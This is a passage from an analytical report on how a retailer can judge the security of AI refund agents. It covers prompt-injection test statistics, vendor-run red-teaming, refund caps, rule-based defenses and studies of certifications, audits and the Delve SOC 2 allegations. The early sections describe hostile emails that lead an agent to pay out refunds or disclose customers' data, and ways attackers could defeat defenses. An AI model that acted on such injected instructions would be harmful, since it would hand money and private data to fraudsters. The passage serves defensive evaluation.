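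A perfect score also leaves some doubt. If the true success rate of attacks were 1%, the probability of 300 failed attacks in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. After zero successes in 300 independent tests, the retailer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. This upper bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of tests. A score of 0 out of 300 is thus compatible with a 1% success rate, which would mean a 63% chance of a loss within 100 emails.

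Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but in practice they aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates as 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The real figures were probably lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts at a hard one mostly fail.

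An attacker who learns from failed attempts can instead make a success more likely. Suppose a fraudster's first email has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the fraudster learns enough from each failure to raise the next email's chance by one percentage point. The probability of at least one success in 20 emails is then about 90%, compared with 18% if the chance stayed at 1%. After the first success, the fraudster can send the same email again, and the retailer may keep paying until someone notices.

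The upper bound of 1% also applies only to attacks like those in the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, made this point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts. By the rule above, the upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks would be about 0.05%. Willison thought AI companies' training seems to make such attacks much harder, but that the 6,000 failures don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would also fail.

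### When the seller writes the test

Anthropic built its own test for agents that use a web browser, and it also sells the agents and their safeguards. In the July version, attackers got ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, claimed much more than the data support. Anthropic selected the scenarios, and even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, the upper bound on the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds would be about 2.3%.

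A company that writes its own test can choose attacks it already knows how to stop, perhaps without meaning to. A company that sells an add-on defense, like Superagent with its scorecard, also benefits when unprotected agents do badly. There are reasons to take Anthropic's test fairly seriously. Anthropic says the scenarios never appear in training. It also published bad results for its own products, which makes a seller's test more believable. Without safeguards, attackers beat the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in 81 of the 129 scenarios, and with safeguards they still beat it in one.

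Figures from an outside tester can still change between versions of a test. Gray Swan also has a benchmark of attacks from its competitions, developed with government institutes and AI companies. In July, the chance of beating Opus 5 within 15 attempts was 2.0%. In September it was 4.8%, after the benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios to 37 and the test had added the handover to older models. If the retailer compares one seller's July score with another's September score, it may mistake a change in the test for a difference between products.

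### The MITRE evaluations

Buyers of conventional security software have had an independent test for years. MITRE, an American nonprofit, tests products that watch a company's computers for intruders. It imitates the methods of known hacking groups and records how well each product detects them. According to SC Media, the 2025 round imitated the hacking group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state-backed group Mustang Panda, and included an attack on cloud systems for the first time.

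MITRE (2025) publishes the results and says it does not rank vendors, but vendors have advertised the results as rankings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) notes that Microsoft had promoted its ranking. Palo Alto Networks advertised "100% technique-level detections" in two successive rounds.

Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said buyers should not trust such claims. According to SecurityWeek, she thought a vendor claiming 100% was probably showing only its favorable results, using settings unrealistic for a real company, or treating the exercise as a contest instead of a chance to improve. Unrealistic settings pose the same problem as a guardrail's threshold, since a product that flags everything will detect every attack. MITRE has since put more emphasis on alert quality and on whether products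 stop attacks.

Three large vendors withdrew from the 2025 round. Microsoft said in June that withdrawing would let it concentrate on its internal security program and new products (Selvaraj, 2025, *Microsoft's participation in MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*). SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks followed in September, also saying they wanted their engineers to work on other things. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

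The stated reason is plausible, because taking part requires a lot of work. But a vendor that has already advertised two perfect scores has little to gain from a third and can easily do worse. None of the three vendors gave this as a reason, and an outsider can't tell how much it mattered. A voluntary test of AI agents could lose its participants in the same way. If only a few sellers take part, a buyer can infer little about a seller from a missing score.

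The test was still useful to buyers who looked past the advertising. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* argues that security products can be black boxes and that independent tests help, especially when the tester shares the data. A buyer can then see which steps of an attack a product missed.

### Red teaming and the charge of theater

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed cases of red teaming in the AI industry and the research on it. Companies and regulators were relying on the practice, but it was unclear what the term covered or what red teaming could show. The team thought companies could use it effectively in private, but argued that presenting it as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater". They also drew up a list of questions to guide future exercises.

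Practice has improved since then, though unevenly. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how a Microsoft team attacks complete products as well as the models inside them. Six months later, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still criticized the field for concentrating on technical flaws in models. Anthropic's cards now break results down by type of work and number of attempts, with safeguards on and off. The September card also discloses that Gray Swan mislabeled some earlier runs, and gives corrected figures. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, includes adversarial tests.

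Developers had published no safety test results for most agents in the AI Agent Index. The statement "we red-team our agent" is useful only if the seller also says who attacked which version, how many attempts they had and how many succeeded.

### Limits on what the agent can do

A payment limit, unlike a guardrail, stays effective when attackers improve. Suppose a fraudster sends the retailer 1,000 hostile emails, each asking for a $200 refund. If 1% succeed, the retailer loses $2,000. If the fraudster improves and 91% succeed, it loses $182,000. But if the payment system limits total refunds to $500 a day, the retailer can't lose more than that per day in refunds, however good the fraudster is.

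The retailer can also check these limits itself. It can request a $51 refund, then keep requesting smaller ones until the total reaches $500, and see whether the payment system refuses. This doesn't require a red team to guess what future attackers will try. But the retailer also needs to check every other way the agent can give something away, such as store credit or free replacements, because a cap on refunds won't cover those.

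Limits also have drawbacks. Once the agent has paid out $500, honest customers have to wait for an employee. A fraudster can still collect $50 refunds below the cap. The cap also doesn't stop the agent from giving a customer false information.

Researchers are developing more flexible limits. Progent and CaMeL, for example, use ordinary software to check an agent's proposed actions against a set of rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a test in which the attackers know the rules. They might falsify the labels that show where information came from, or persuade a person to approve a harmful action. According to the paper, nobody knew as of June 2026 whether such defenses would hold up against strong adaptive attacks. These defenses are also harder for a buyer to check than a fixed cap. If a rule allows refunds only for "genuine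 complaints", something has to judge which complaints are genuine, and a fraudster can try to fool it as they would a guardrail.

Willison advises against deploying any agent that could do irreversible damage if hit by prompt injection. The retailer can absorb a few bad refunds, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has sent it to a stranger. So the retailer should first check that the agent can open only the account of the customer who wrote in. An employee can test this by writing from one account and asking for the details of another.

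## Do certified organizations suffer fewer breaches?

The retailer can check a refund cap in an afternoon, but it would need records of many companies and their breaches to learn whether certified sellers lose customers' data less often than uncertified ones. The studies that have used such records are observational. The researchers didn't decide which companies got certified or audited, so the companies they compared may have differed from the start. None of the studies covers AI agents.

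### TRUSTe and BBBOnline

In the early 2000s, TRUSTe and BBBOnline were the best-known sellers of privacy seals for websites. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared their member lists with test results from a company called SiteAdvisor. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

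Among roughly half a million popular sites, 50 of the 924 with a TRUSTe seal (5.4%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. The difference remained after Edelman allowed for each site's popularity. It also remained among sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

By these counts, about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. A visitor who knew this should have lowered their confidence that a site was trustworthy from 97.5% to 94.6% after seeing the seal.

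TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its rules didn't limit how much email a site could send or prohibit spyware in its downloads. One certified site's sign-up form led to 485 emails a week. A site like that gains a lot from looking respectable, and it could easily get the seal.

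BBBOnline was stricter. Applicants had to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Only 3 of its 287 sites (1%) failed SiteAdvisor's tests. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.4, but the estimate is based on very few failures. If the 287 sites had been no better than others, about seven would have failed on average, and there would still have been about a 7% chance of three or fewer failing.

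The two seals had similar maximum fees, $7,999 a year for TRUSTe and $7,000 for BBBOnline, so the fee can't explain much of the difference. Spence's condition depends on how much more a bad site must spend to qualify than a good one, and BBBOnline's checks widened that gap.

In response to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that it rejected 12% of applicants and required every site it certified to change something first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor tended to mislabel good sites as untrustworthy. Edelman had named four bad members. TRUSTe said that two had left the program, a third had never been certified but was on the public list because of a database error, and the fourth was still certified and would have to submit its software for a new certification. Edelman answered in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that one of the two former members had held its certificate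 for at least 13 months and that its practices had been bad all along.

Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so he had some stake in its tests. The tests also measured spam and spyware more than the privacy promises TRUSTe certified, although visitors probably cared about both. Neither problem explains why BBBOnline's sites did better on the same tests.

Commenting for TRUSTe under the company's reply, Carolyn Hodge said that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to get companies to change. If so, TRUSTe may have made its members safer, even though they remained worse than average. Edelman's data can't rule this out, because he compared sites with each other and didn't measure the same site before and after certification. The matched comparison of shops with and without security seals has the same limitation.

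Edelman also checked old TRUSTe member lists against SiteAdvisor's later tests. None of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by those tests, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. He had to assume that sites hadn't changed their behavior in the meantime. Still, the increase is what one would expect if honest companies gave the seal its reputation and others then joined to benefit from it.

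### Audits and data breaches

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law passed in 2002, requires publicly traded companies to report on their internal controls over financial reporting. Managers give their own assessment under Section 302, and an outside auditor also gives an opinion under Section 404. The audit resembles a SOC 2 examination, but the auditors' opinions are public, so researchers can compare them with breaches.

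*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) examines whether auditors' opinions under Sarbanes-Oxley predict breaches, using data on 3,398 US-listed companies from 2005 to 2015. The data included 213 breaches at 184 of the companies. Westland concludes that breaches are about 8.5% more frequent when the auditor's opinion is negative, but the paper's results don't support that conclusion.

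The 8.5% comes from a regression that estimates the number of days until a company's next breach. The starting estimate is 2,048 days, and a favorable opinion changes it by 175 days, or 8.5%. The regression gives this change as minus 175 days, which would mean that companies with favorable opinions had their next breach sooner, but a later table shows it as plus 175. The estimate is about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The model explains 0.66% of the variation, not about two-thirds, as the text states. The study therefore gives no good evidence that the auditors' opinions predicted breaches in general. A separate result for payment card fraud is statistically significant, but the data contain at most 12 breaches of that kind.

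Westland also reports that auditors gave negative opinions in 16.9% of cases in 2004 and about 2% by 2009. He suggests that either companies had improved their controls or they had become better at convincing auditors. A retailer that sees only favorable SOC 2 reports likewise can't tell which has happened.

*Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) uses a better design to study 1,214 breaches at 524 listed companies. About a quarter of the breaches involved hacking or malicious software, and most of the rest involved mishandled data, such as lost laptops. Careful companies may choose better auditors, which would make good auditing look protective even if it did nothing. Liu therefore looked for events that changed how auditors worked without their clients having asked for the change.

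One such event was an auditor's first inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a US regulator that checks auditors' work. Auditors were first inspected at different times, so Liu could compare the clients of inspected auditors with those of auditors not yet inspected. The inspected auditors' clients were about 20% less likely to suffer a breach. But this result is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. The decline also began in the year before the inspection, so the inspection may not have caused all of it.

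The other event was a breach at one of an auditor's clients, from which the auditor might learn something useful for its other clients. The auditor's clients in other states became about 40% less likely to suffer a breach, though the effect took at least two years to appear. When Liu controlled for year-to-year changes specific to each state, the estimated effect was larger but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

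A financial audit could plausibly protect customers' data because auditors check who can get into the systems behind the accounts, and those systems often hold customers' records too. People Liu interviewed said companies find it hard to tighten access to financial data alone. After auditors learned from a breach at one client, their other clients reported more weaknesses in their controls but suffered fewer breaches. A seller whose audit report lists more weaknesses than last year's may therefore be getting safer.

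Every company in the study was audited, so these results concern the quality of audits, not whether having one helps. They fit the Gujarat trial, in which auditors also did better work when someone checked it.

### SOC 2 and breaches

No published study appears to compare breaches at companies with and without a SOC 2 report. The closest is a study by the accounting researcher Schoenfeld (2022), which looked at which companies buy SOC audits and what the audits cost, but not whether they prevent breaches.

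Part of the reason is probably that SOC 2 reports are confidential. Edelman could download TRUSTe's member list, but there is no complete public list of companies with a SOC 2 report. Breaches are also hard to count. Westland cites industry estimates that only 3% to 30% of them become public. A company with a SOC 2 report may also be better at noticing breaches, or more likely to have customers whose contracts require it to disclose them.

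The retailer therefore has no measured reduction in breaches to rely on when a seller hands over a SOC 2 report. This doesn't show that the reports fail to reduce breaches. Liu's results make some benefit plausible, particularly for controls that accountants are used to checking, such as who has access to a database, but they provide much less evidence about prompt injection.

### Certified products

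Common Criteria certificates cover products instead of companies, so they are closer to what the retailer wants to know about. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (*sec-certs*, 2023) collected 5,356 of these certificates and used software to match them with the US government's public database of known flaws. They found at least one flaw for 362 certificates (about 7%). About 59% of the flaws became public after the product was certified.

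The 7% is a minimum, because the software could match only 13% of the certificates to any product in the database. It also doesn't show whether certification helps, because the researchers had no comparable figure for uncertified products.

They could, however, compare products that had gone through more and less demanding evaluations. Products with more demanding evaluations tended to have less severe flaws. For six of nine requirements, including independent testing and test coverage, the correlations with severity ran from −0.24 to −0.35, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none. Janovsky and colleagues call this strong, but most statisticians would call it weak to moderate. The number of flaws hardly varied with the requirements, with correlations no stronger than −0.08.

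The products at higher levels may also have differed in kind or in how closely researchers examined them. The team left out smart cards because flaws in them rarely reach the database, which would have made the cards look almost perfectly secure.

Some certificates covered much less than a buyer would assume. One network camera was evaluated on the assumption that attackers could not connect a device to its local network, so the evaluators probably never tested its network interface. The certificate would not cover an office that put the camera on a shared network. Another product had three flaws that were already public when it was certified, and the vendor issued a certified update to fix them three years later.

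### The 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations for five basic security measures: firewalls, secure settings, access control, malware protection, and prompt security updates. For the basic certificate, an organization answers a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organization's systems.

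In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, Britain's cyber security minister Feryal Clark said the government could now prove the scheme worked. She cited "recent insurance data" showing that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a blog post by Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, traces the data to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. Neither source gives the number of organizations or claims, the period covered, or any description of the uncertified group, and no detailed account of the calculation seems to be public.

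The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned from a research firm, cites an earlier figure of 80% fewer claims, based on data from 2022. That figure compares certified organizations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. The 92% figure may come from the same comparison with newer data.

Either way, the figure counts insurance claims, not breaches, and a breach may not lead to a claim. According to *Cyber Liability Insurance*, a page from IASME, the company that runs the scheme, the free policy is for organizations with a turnover of less than £20 million. It pays up to £25,000 and doesn't cover money stolen through cyber fraud. Assured (2025) quotes government research in which insured organizations often thought a claim wasn't worth making, partly because their premiums might rise.

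The certified organizations also chose to get certified, so they may already have been more careful than the rest. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* points out that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organizations had been certified. Many of the users DSIT surveyed thought they would have adopted the controls even without the certificate.

An invented example shows how this could produce the whole 92% even if the certificate prevented nothing. Suppose 10% of uncertified organizations have an incident in a year and half of those make a claim, which gives 5 claims per 100 organizations. The certified organizations were already careful, so only 4% have an incident. Many have forgotten they have the policy because it came free with the certificate, so only one in ten of those with an incident makes a claim. That gives 0.4 claims per 100 organizations, which is 92%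 fewer.

Self-selection would have to be strong to explain all of such a large difference, and there are reasons to think the controls cause some of it. In DSIT's survey, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. Those organizations didn't apply simply because they were unusually careful. DSIT also cites a 2015 analysis of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet, in which the five controls dealt with 99%. In a later study of 20 small and medium-sized companies, the controls fully dealt with 69% of the flaws and partly with another 29%. So the controls probably prevent some attacks, but we can't tell from the insurance figure how many.

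The government can't answer the question from its own records. In December 2025, a member of Parliament asked how many organizations that reported cyber incidents had been certified beforehand. The minister, Narayan (2025), answered that the government knows which organizations are certified but holds no data on whether they reported an incident, and then cited the 92% figure. The insurer could improve on that figure by publishing claims for the same organizations before and after certification. It could also compare organizations that certified only because a contract required it with similar organizations that had no such contract.

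DSIT's evaluation doesn't show whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches either. The researchers surveyed 606 current and former users and 516 organizations that had never been certified. They asked for opinions instead of measuring successful attacks, because such attacks are rare and organizations often don't disclose them. Of the users, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But the uncertified organizations were about as confident in their own understanding of security. The researchers attributed this to overconfidence, which could affect the certified organizations too.

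The users had a clearer view of the commercial benefits, because a company knows when it wins a contract but usually can't tell when a breach has been prevented. Of those surveyed, 69% thought the certificate had made them more competitive. Only 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage risks from their suppliers, and 57% said it was too hard to tell.

In the same survey, 42% of the 53 organizations with ISO 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but the retailer shouldn't assume that a seller with a more elaborate certificate has the basics in place.

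| Evidence | Sample | Outcome | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe (Edelman) | 924 sealed sites and about 528,000 others | Spam, spyware and other bad practices | 5.4% untrustworthy with the seal, 2.5% without | The outcome differs from what TRUSTe certified |
| BBBOnline (Edelman) | 287 sealed sites and about 529,000 others | The same | 1.0% with the seal, 2.5% without | Only three failures, so it could be chance |
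| Sarbanes-Oxley opinions (Westland) | 3,398 listed companies, 213 breaches | Time to the next reported breach | No reliable link | Contradictory signs and a very poor fit |
| Better auditing (Liu) | 1,214 breaches at 524 listed companies | Reported breaches | About 20% and 40% less likely | Estimates are fragile, and the audits were financial |
| Common Criteria (Janovsky and colleagues) | 5,356 certificates | Publicly known flaws | Stricter evaluation went with less severe flaws | No uncertified products for comparison |
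| Cyber Essentials (Anne W) | Not published | Insurance claims | 92% less likely | No published method, and organizations chose to certify |

### Single controls

A certificate covers many controls, so even a good study of certificates wouldn't show which controls helped. Some researchers and insurance companies have therefore looked at controls one at a time.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed studies of how well individual controls work. The most effective was reducing the number of systems that attackers can reach from the internet, followed by installing security updates quickly. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, protected individual accounts well but protected whole organizations less well when they applied it inconsistently. Woods and Seymour concluded that how an organization implements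 a control matters more than whether it can say it has one.

In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, Marsh McLennan (2023) compared its clients' security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Organizations that hardened their systems, for example by switching off features they didn't need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Multi-factor authentication reduced the likelihood by a factor of about 1.4, and only when organizations used it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

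Marsh McLennan is an insurance broker that also sells advice on cyber risk, so it benefits when companies believe they can use its data to decide what to buy. Its clients also had a reason to overstate their security on a form that could affect their premiums. But a broker with claims data can at least check which answers were associated with losses, and sellers of certificates rarely do that. Like the studies of certificates, this study can't separate the effect of a control from the effects of other habits at the companies that adopt it.

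Both sources suggest that the retailer ask a more precise question. Almost every seller is likely to say yes to "Do you use multi-factor authentication?" If the retailer instead asks "Which accounts can log in without it?", a seller will find it harder to give a favorable answer unless it has enforced multi-factor authentication across its accounts.

### Why safer companies can report more breaches

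Large companies spend more on security and are more attractive to attackers. Liu found that larger companies were more likely to suffer a breach. This is one reason some companies that spend more on security also report more incidents, which can make the spending look useless or even harmful.

Another is detection. Researchers can count only the breaches that somebody noticed:

probability of a detected breach = probability of a breach × probability of noticing it

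Suppose 10 of 100 companies without monitoring software suffer a breach, but only 2 of them notice. Among 100 similar companies with the software, 6 suffer a breach and 5 notice. The second group had 40% fewer breaches but would appear in the data with more than twice as many.

Companies also buy security after something has gone wrong. If a company suffers a breach in March and hires an auditor in June, yearly data will show both in the same year. A researcher who doesn't know the order may conclude that audited companies have more breaches. Researchers could make the same mistake with certificates, since a customer may demand one after an incident.

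These effects can also hide a scheme's benefits. If a seller installs better monitoring because of a SOC 2 examination, its count of known breaches may rise for a year or two even as its customers become safer. A retailer comparing a seller that has two recorded incidents with one that has none should ask how each would detect an incident.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Many sellers describe their security by how much work they do, such as how many attacks they simulated or flaws they found. That work reduces risk only if it leads them to change the product.

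Suppose a seller uses AI to look for flaws in the free software that its refund agent depends on, and reports 5,000 of them to the software's maintainers. A year later, the maintainers have fixed 200. The seller can truthfully tell customers that it found 5,000 flaws, but 4,800 of them are still in the software.

The search could still be useful despite the low share, because repairs take time and maintainers can't fix a flaw they don't know about. But anyone running the software is exposed until maintainers fix the flaw and users install the update. A longer list of known flaws could even increase the risk if it leaked. The retailer should therefore ask a seller how many serious flaws the red team found, how many are still open, and how long the last ten took to fix.

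### Data on AI agents

No public record appears to link incidents involving AI agents to the certificates their sellers held. The AI Agent Index recorded what developers disclosed about 30 agents, but not how often the agents leaked data or paid out money they shouldn't have. Attack tests measure how often attacks succeed, but the attackers in those tests aren't a sample of real fraudsters.

Even with good records, a study would need many companies. In Liu's data, about 1.2% of companies had a known breach in a given year. If a certificate halved that rate, a researcher would have to follow about 3,900 certified companies and 3,900 uncertified ones for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% level. Far fewer companies sell refund agents, and their products change so often that several years of data would mostly describe versions nobody uses anymore.

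Improper refunds should be easier to study than breaches because they happen more often and show up in the accounts. If several hundred retailers recorded them the same way, along with the number of emails each agent handled, a researcher could compare certified and uncertified agents within months. The researcher would still have to account for self-selection, since a retailer that insists on a certificate may also set lower refund limits.

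### What the better schemes have in common

The schemes with better results relied less on the applicant's own account. BBBOnline looked at how applicants had handled complaints, while TRUSTe mostly accepted applicants' own statements about themselves. In Liu's study, breaches became less likely after a regulator inspected the auditors. Certified products that had gone through more thorough independent testing had less severe flaws.

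Cyber Essentials fits this pattern less well, because its basic certificate depends on a questionnaire. Its advantage may come from covering a few specific protections against common attacks, so that an organization has to do something useful to pass. The insurer could test whether independent checks add anything by publishing separate claim rates for the basic and Plus certificates.

Stricter checks are expensive, though, and few companies volunteer for them. BBBOnline had a backlog of applicants and reported only 631 privacy certificates. It later closed the program to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had joined. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, which involved less scrutiny, had about 50,000 members, and Edelman found those members somewhat less trustworthy.

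## The SOC 2 case: Delve and the accountants' response

SOC 2 reports are far more common than BBBOnline's privacy certificates ever were, and some accountants think the reports have become too easy to get. In February 2026, several of them told the Journal of Accountancy that software vendors were pushing auditors to work too fast. A month later, an anonymous customer accused one such vendor, Delve, of supplying reports with made-up results.

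### The accountants' complaint

Dozens of vendors sell software that helps a company prepare for a SOC 2 examination, and some promise that it will take weeks or even hours. Most aren't accounting firms and can't issue the report, so they refer customers to firms that can. Those firms are often small, and the marketing sometimes alludes to thousands of reports a year.

Such volumes leave little time for checking. If a firm has ten examiners who each work 1,800 hours a year, and it issues 2,000 reports a year, it has nine hours per report to plan the work, test dozens of controls and write up the results. A template saves much of that time. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from such a firm are "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it".

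Referrals also make the usual conflict of interest worse. If a vendor sends an auditor 500 clients a year at $2,000 each, the auditor could lose $1 million a year by displeasing the vendor, compared with $2,000 by displeasing a single client.

The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. The accountants partly agree, because software can collect evidence directly from a client's systems, whereas clients used to send dozens of screenshots. Lower costs also help good startups that can't spare hundreds of hours for an examination.

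The accountants who criticized fast SOC 2 reports sell slower ones, so they have a commercial interest. Linton, of the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, spoke of "intense fee pressures" on midsize firms, which cheaper competitors would cause even if their audits were just as good. The accountants named no vendor and gave no count of bad reports, so in February the case against fast reports was mostly their opinion.

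### What the leaked files contained

Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and the company went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Insight Partners' *Delve Raises $32M Series A to Build AI Agents for Compliance* puts Delve's customer count in 2025 at more than 500. By March 2026, Delve claimed more than 1,700.

In December 2025, hundreds of Delve customers received an anonymous email claiming that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to confidential audit reports open to the public, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, told customers that the accusations were false and their reports were valid. But he confirmed that human error had made public a document with links to draft reports.

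*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) analyzes the leaked files. DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who works for a former Delve customer and worked with people at other customers.

The leak contained 575 files, of which 494 were SOC 2 reports and 81 were ISO 27001 forms. DeepDelver searched the reports for one sentence about security software and found it in 493 of them. Another sentence, with a grammatical error, was in 492. News of the post spread with the claim that 493 of the reports were nearly identical, but the shared sentences show only that the reports came from a common template, which Delve doesn't deny. A few drafts had "g" or "sdf" in place of the company's name, so some of the files were probably tests, and the number of real customers was probably lower than 494.

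The results of the auditor's tests are stronger evidence. A company can reasonably start from a template when it describes its own system, but the auditor is supposed to choose the tests and record what they showed. DeepDelver found identical tests and results in all 259 Type II reports.

For example, all 259 reports stated that the auditor couldn't test the company's response to security incidents because the company had reported none. That could be true. At the yearly breach rate of 1.2% in Liu's data on listed companies, there is about a 46% chance that none of 259 companies would have a breach in three months. Minor incidents are more common than breaches, so the chance of no incidents at all is lower, but their absence alone doesn't prove much.

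All 259 reports also stated that no customer had left during the period and that no key employee's role had changed significantly, which is much harder to believe. Even if each company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance of all 259 doing so would be about one in 590,000. The sentence about incidents was also missing the same word in every report. Auditors can reuse their wording, but somebody has to check whether each company lost a customer, and for many of these companies it seems nobody did.

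Some customers' draft reports already contained the auditor's tests, results and favorable opinion before the customers had described their company or signed anything. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) mentions a further allegation that some conclusions existed before the examination period had ended. DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports for several companies and found that the auditor's only change was to add a digital signature.

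### Board minutes and trust pages

Delve gave customers a form for proving that their board had met, with the minutes already written except for the names, dates and any action items. The minutes listed topics such as revenue, hiring and risk, and could pass for an agenda. DeepDelver's company used the form to document a meeting that never took place. The Type II reports then stated that the auditor had inspected evidence of regular board meetings and found no exceptions.

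Another, more serious accusation depends mostly on DeepDelver's word. DeepDelver says that some employees at the company had not done their security training or background checks before the audit period began, and that Delve marked these tasks as complete and supplied the same standard evidence for each person. If so, Delve invented the evidence itself, whereas with the minutes it provided a text that the customer chose to misuse.

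Before doing any work, new customers could also publish a trust center that showed a full set of security measures as complete. The one for DeepDelver's company listed a penetration test and data recovery exercises that never happened, and the list was the same after the company received its SOC 2 report. DeepDelver then collected 322 public trust centers of Delve customers that listed only SOC 2, and all but one showed the same 51 controls.

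If every customer got the same completed list on the first day, customers who had done the work were no more likely to display it than those who hadn't. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and a buyer could learn from the page only that the seller used Delve. Identical lists don't prove, however, that any particular company lacked a control.

Delve's software also used a customer's policies to answer security questionnaires from buyers. DeepDelver's company had adopted Delve's standard policies, so the answers described device management software that the company didn't have. A buyer who compared the trust center, the policies and the questionnaire would have found them consistent, because they all came from the same templates.

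### How little work it took

Delve first asked DeepDelver's company for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000, a price that also covered an ISO 27001 certificate and a penetration test. DeepDelver says the company received only an automated scan instead of a penetration test. Getting the SOC 2 report took about 4 hours plus 2 hours per employee, or 24 hours for a company of ten. When DeepDelver's company later did the work properly, it took more than 200 hours.

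If DeepDelver's account is right, a seller with hardly any security could get the report for about the same money and time as a careful one, so the report didn't meet Spence's condition for a useful signal.

DeepDelver has reasons to blame Delve. DeepDelver admits that its own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies, closed deals with the help of its trust center, and kept quiet when questionnaire answers were false. These admissions make the account more believable, though they carry less risk for an anonymous writer. The identical results in the leaked files depend less on DeepDelver's honesty, because DeepDelver published the files and anyone can search them.

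### Delve's defense

Delve replied on March 20, according to Inc. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company denied producing fake reports or evidence. It said that licensed auditors independently test each customer's controls and issue the final report. It argued that similar wording is normal because most compliance software offers a fixed set of controls based on common standards. It called its minutes, policies and forms "starting points only", which customers must review and change themselves.

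This is a fair answer to part of the criticism. Template minutes are no more fraudulent than a template contract, and a customer who signs minutes for a meeting that never happened is responsible for the lie. Common standards can also explain why hundreds of companies list the same controls, but not why the companies have the same results, because no standard determines events such as whether a company loses a customer.

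Delve says the customer edits a draft report before the auditor tests anything, which fits DeepDelver's account of the order. Delve and DeepDelver disagree about what the auditors did next. The unchanged final reports suggest that they did very little, but the auditors' working papers, which aren't public, would be better evidence. Most of the leaked SOC 2 drafts carried the name of the audit firm Accorp. Development Corporate, a consultancy's blog, reported that Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

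In early April, Kaushik apologized to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was dropping audit firms that didn't meet its standards, halting all automation that interacted with audits, and offering every customer a free new audit and penetration test. This implies that Delve had automated some of the process around audits and had worked with auditors it no longer trusted, but it isn't an admission of fabrication. In March, Delve had still described its auditors as established firms that the whole industry used.

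Kaushik also accused an unnamed attacker of buying Delve's product under false pretenses, copying the spreadsheet and using it in a smear campaign. How DeepDelver got the files might matter in court, but it doesn't change what they contain. Kaushik's accusation supports the spreadsheet's authenticity, since he identified it as Delve's own. He also complained of cherry-picked screenshots, which may be a fair criticism of some of the post, but not of a count that covers all 259 Type II reports.

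### Y Combinator and the courts

The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes what it describes as a leaked message from Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, saying the program had asked Delve to leave because founders in the program have to be able to trust each other. Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, called the departure "parting ways".

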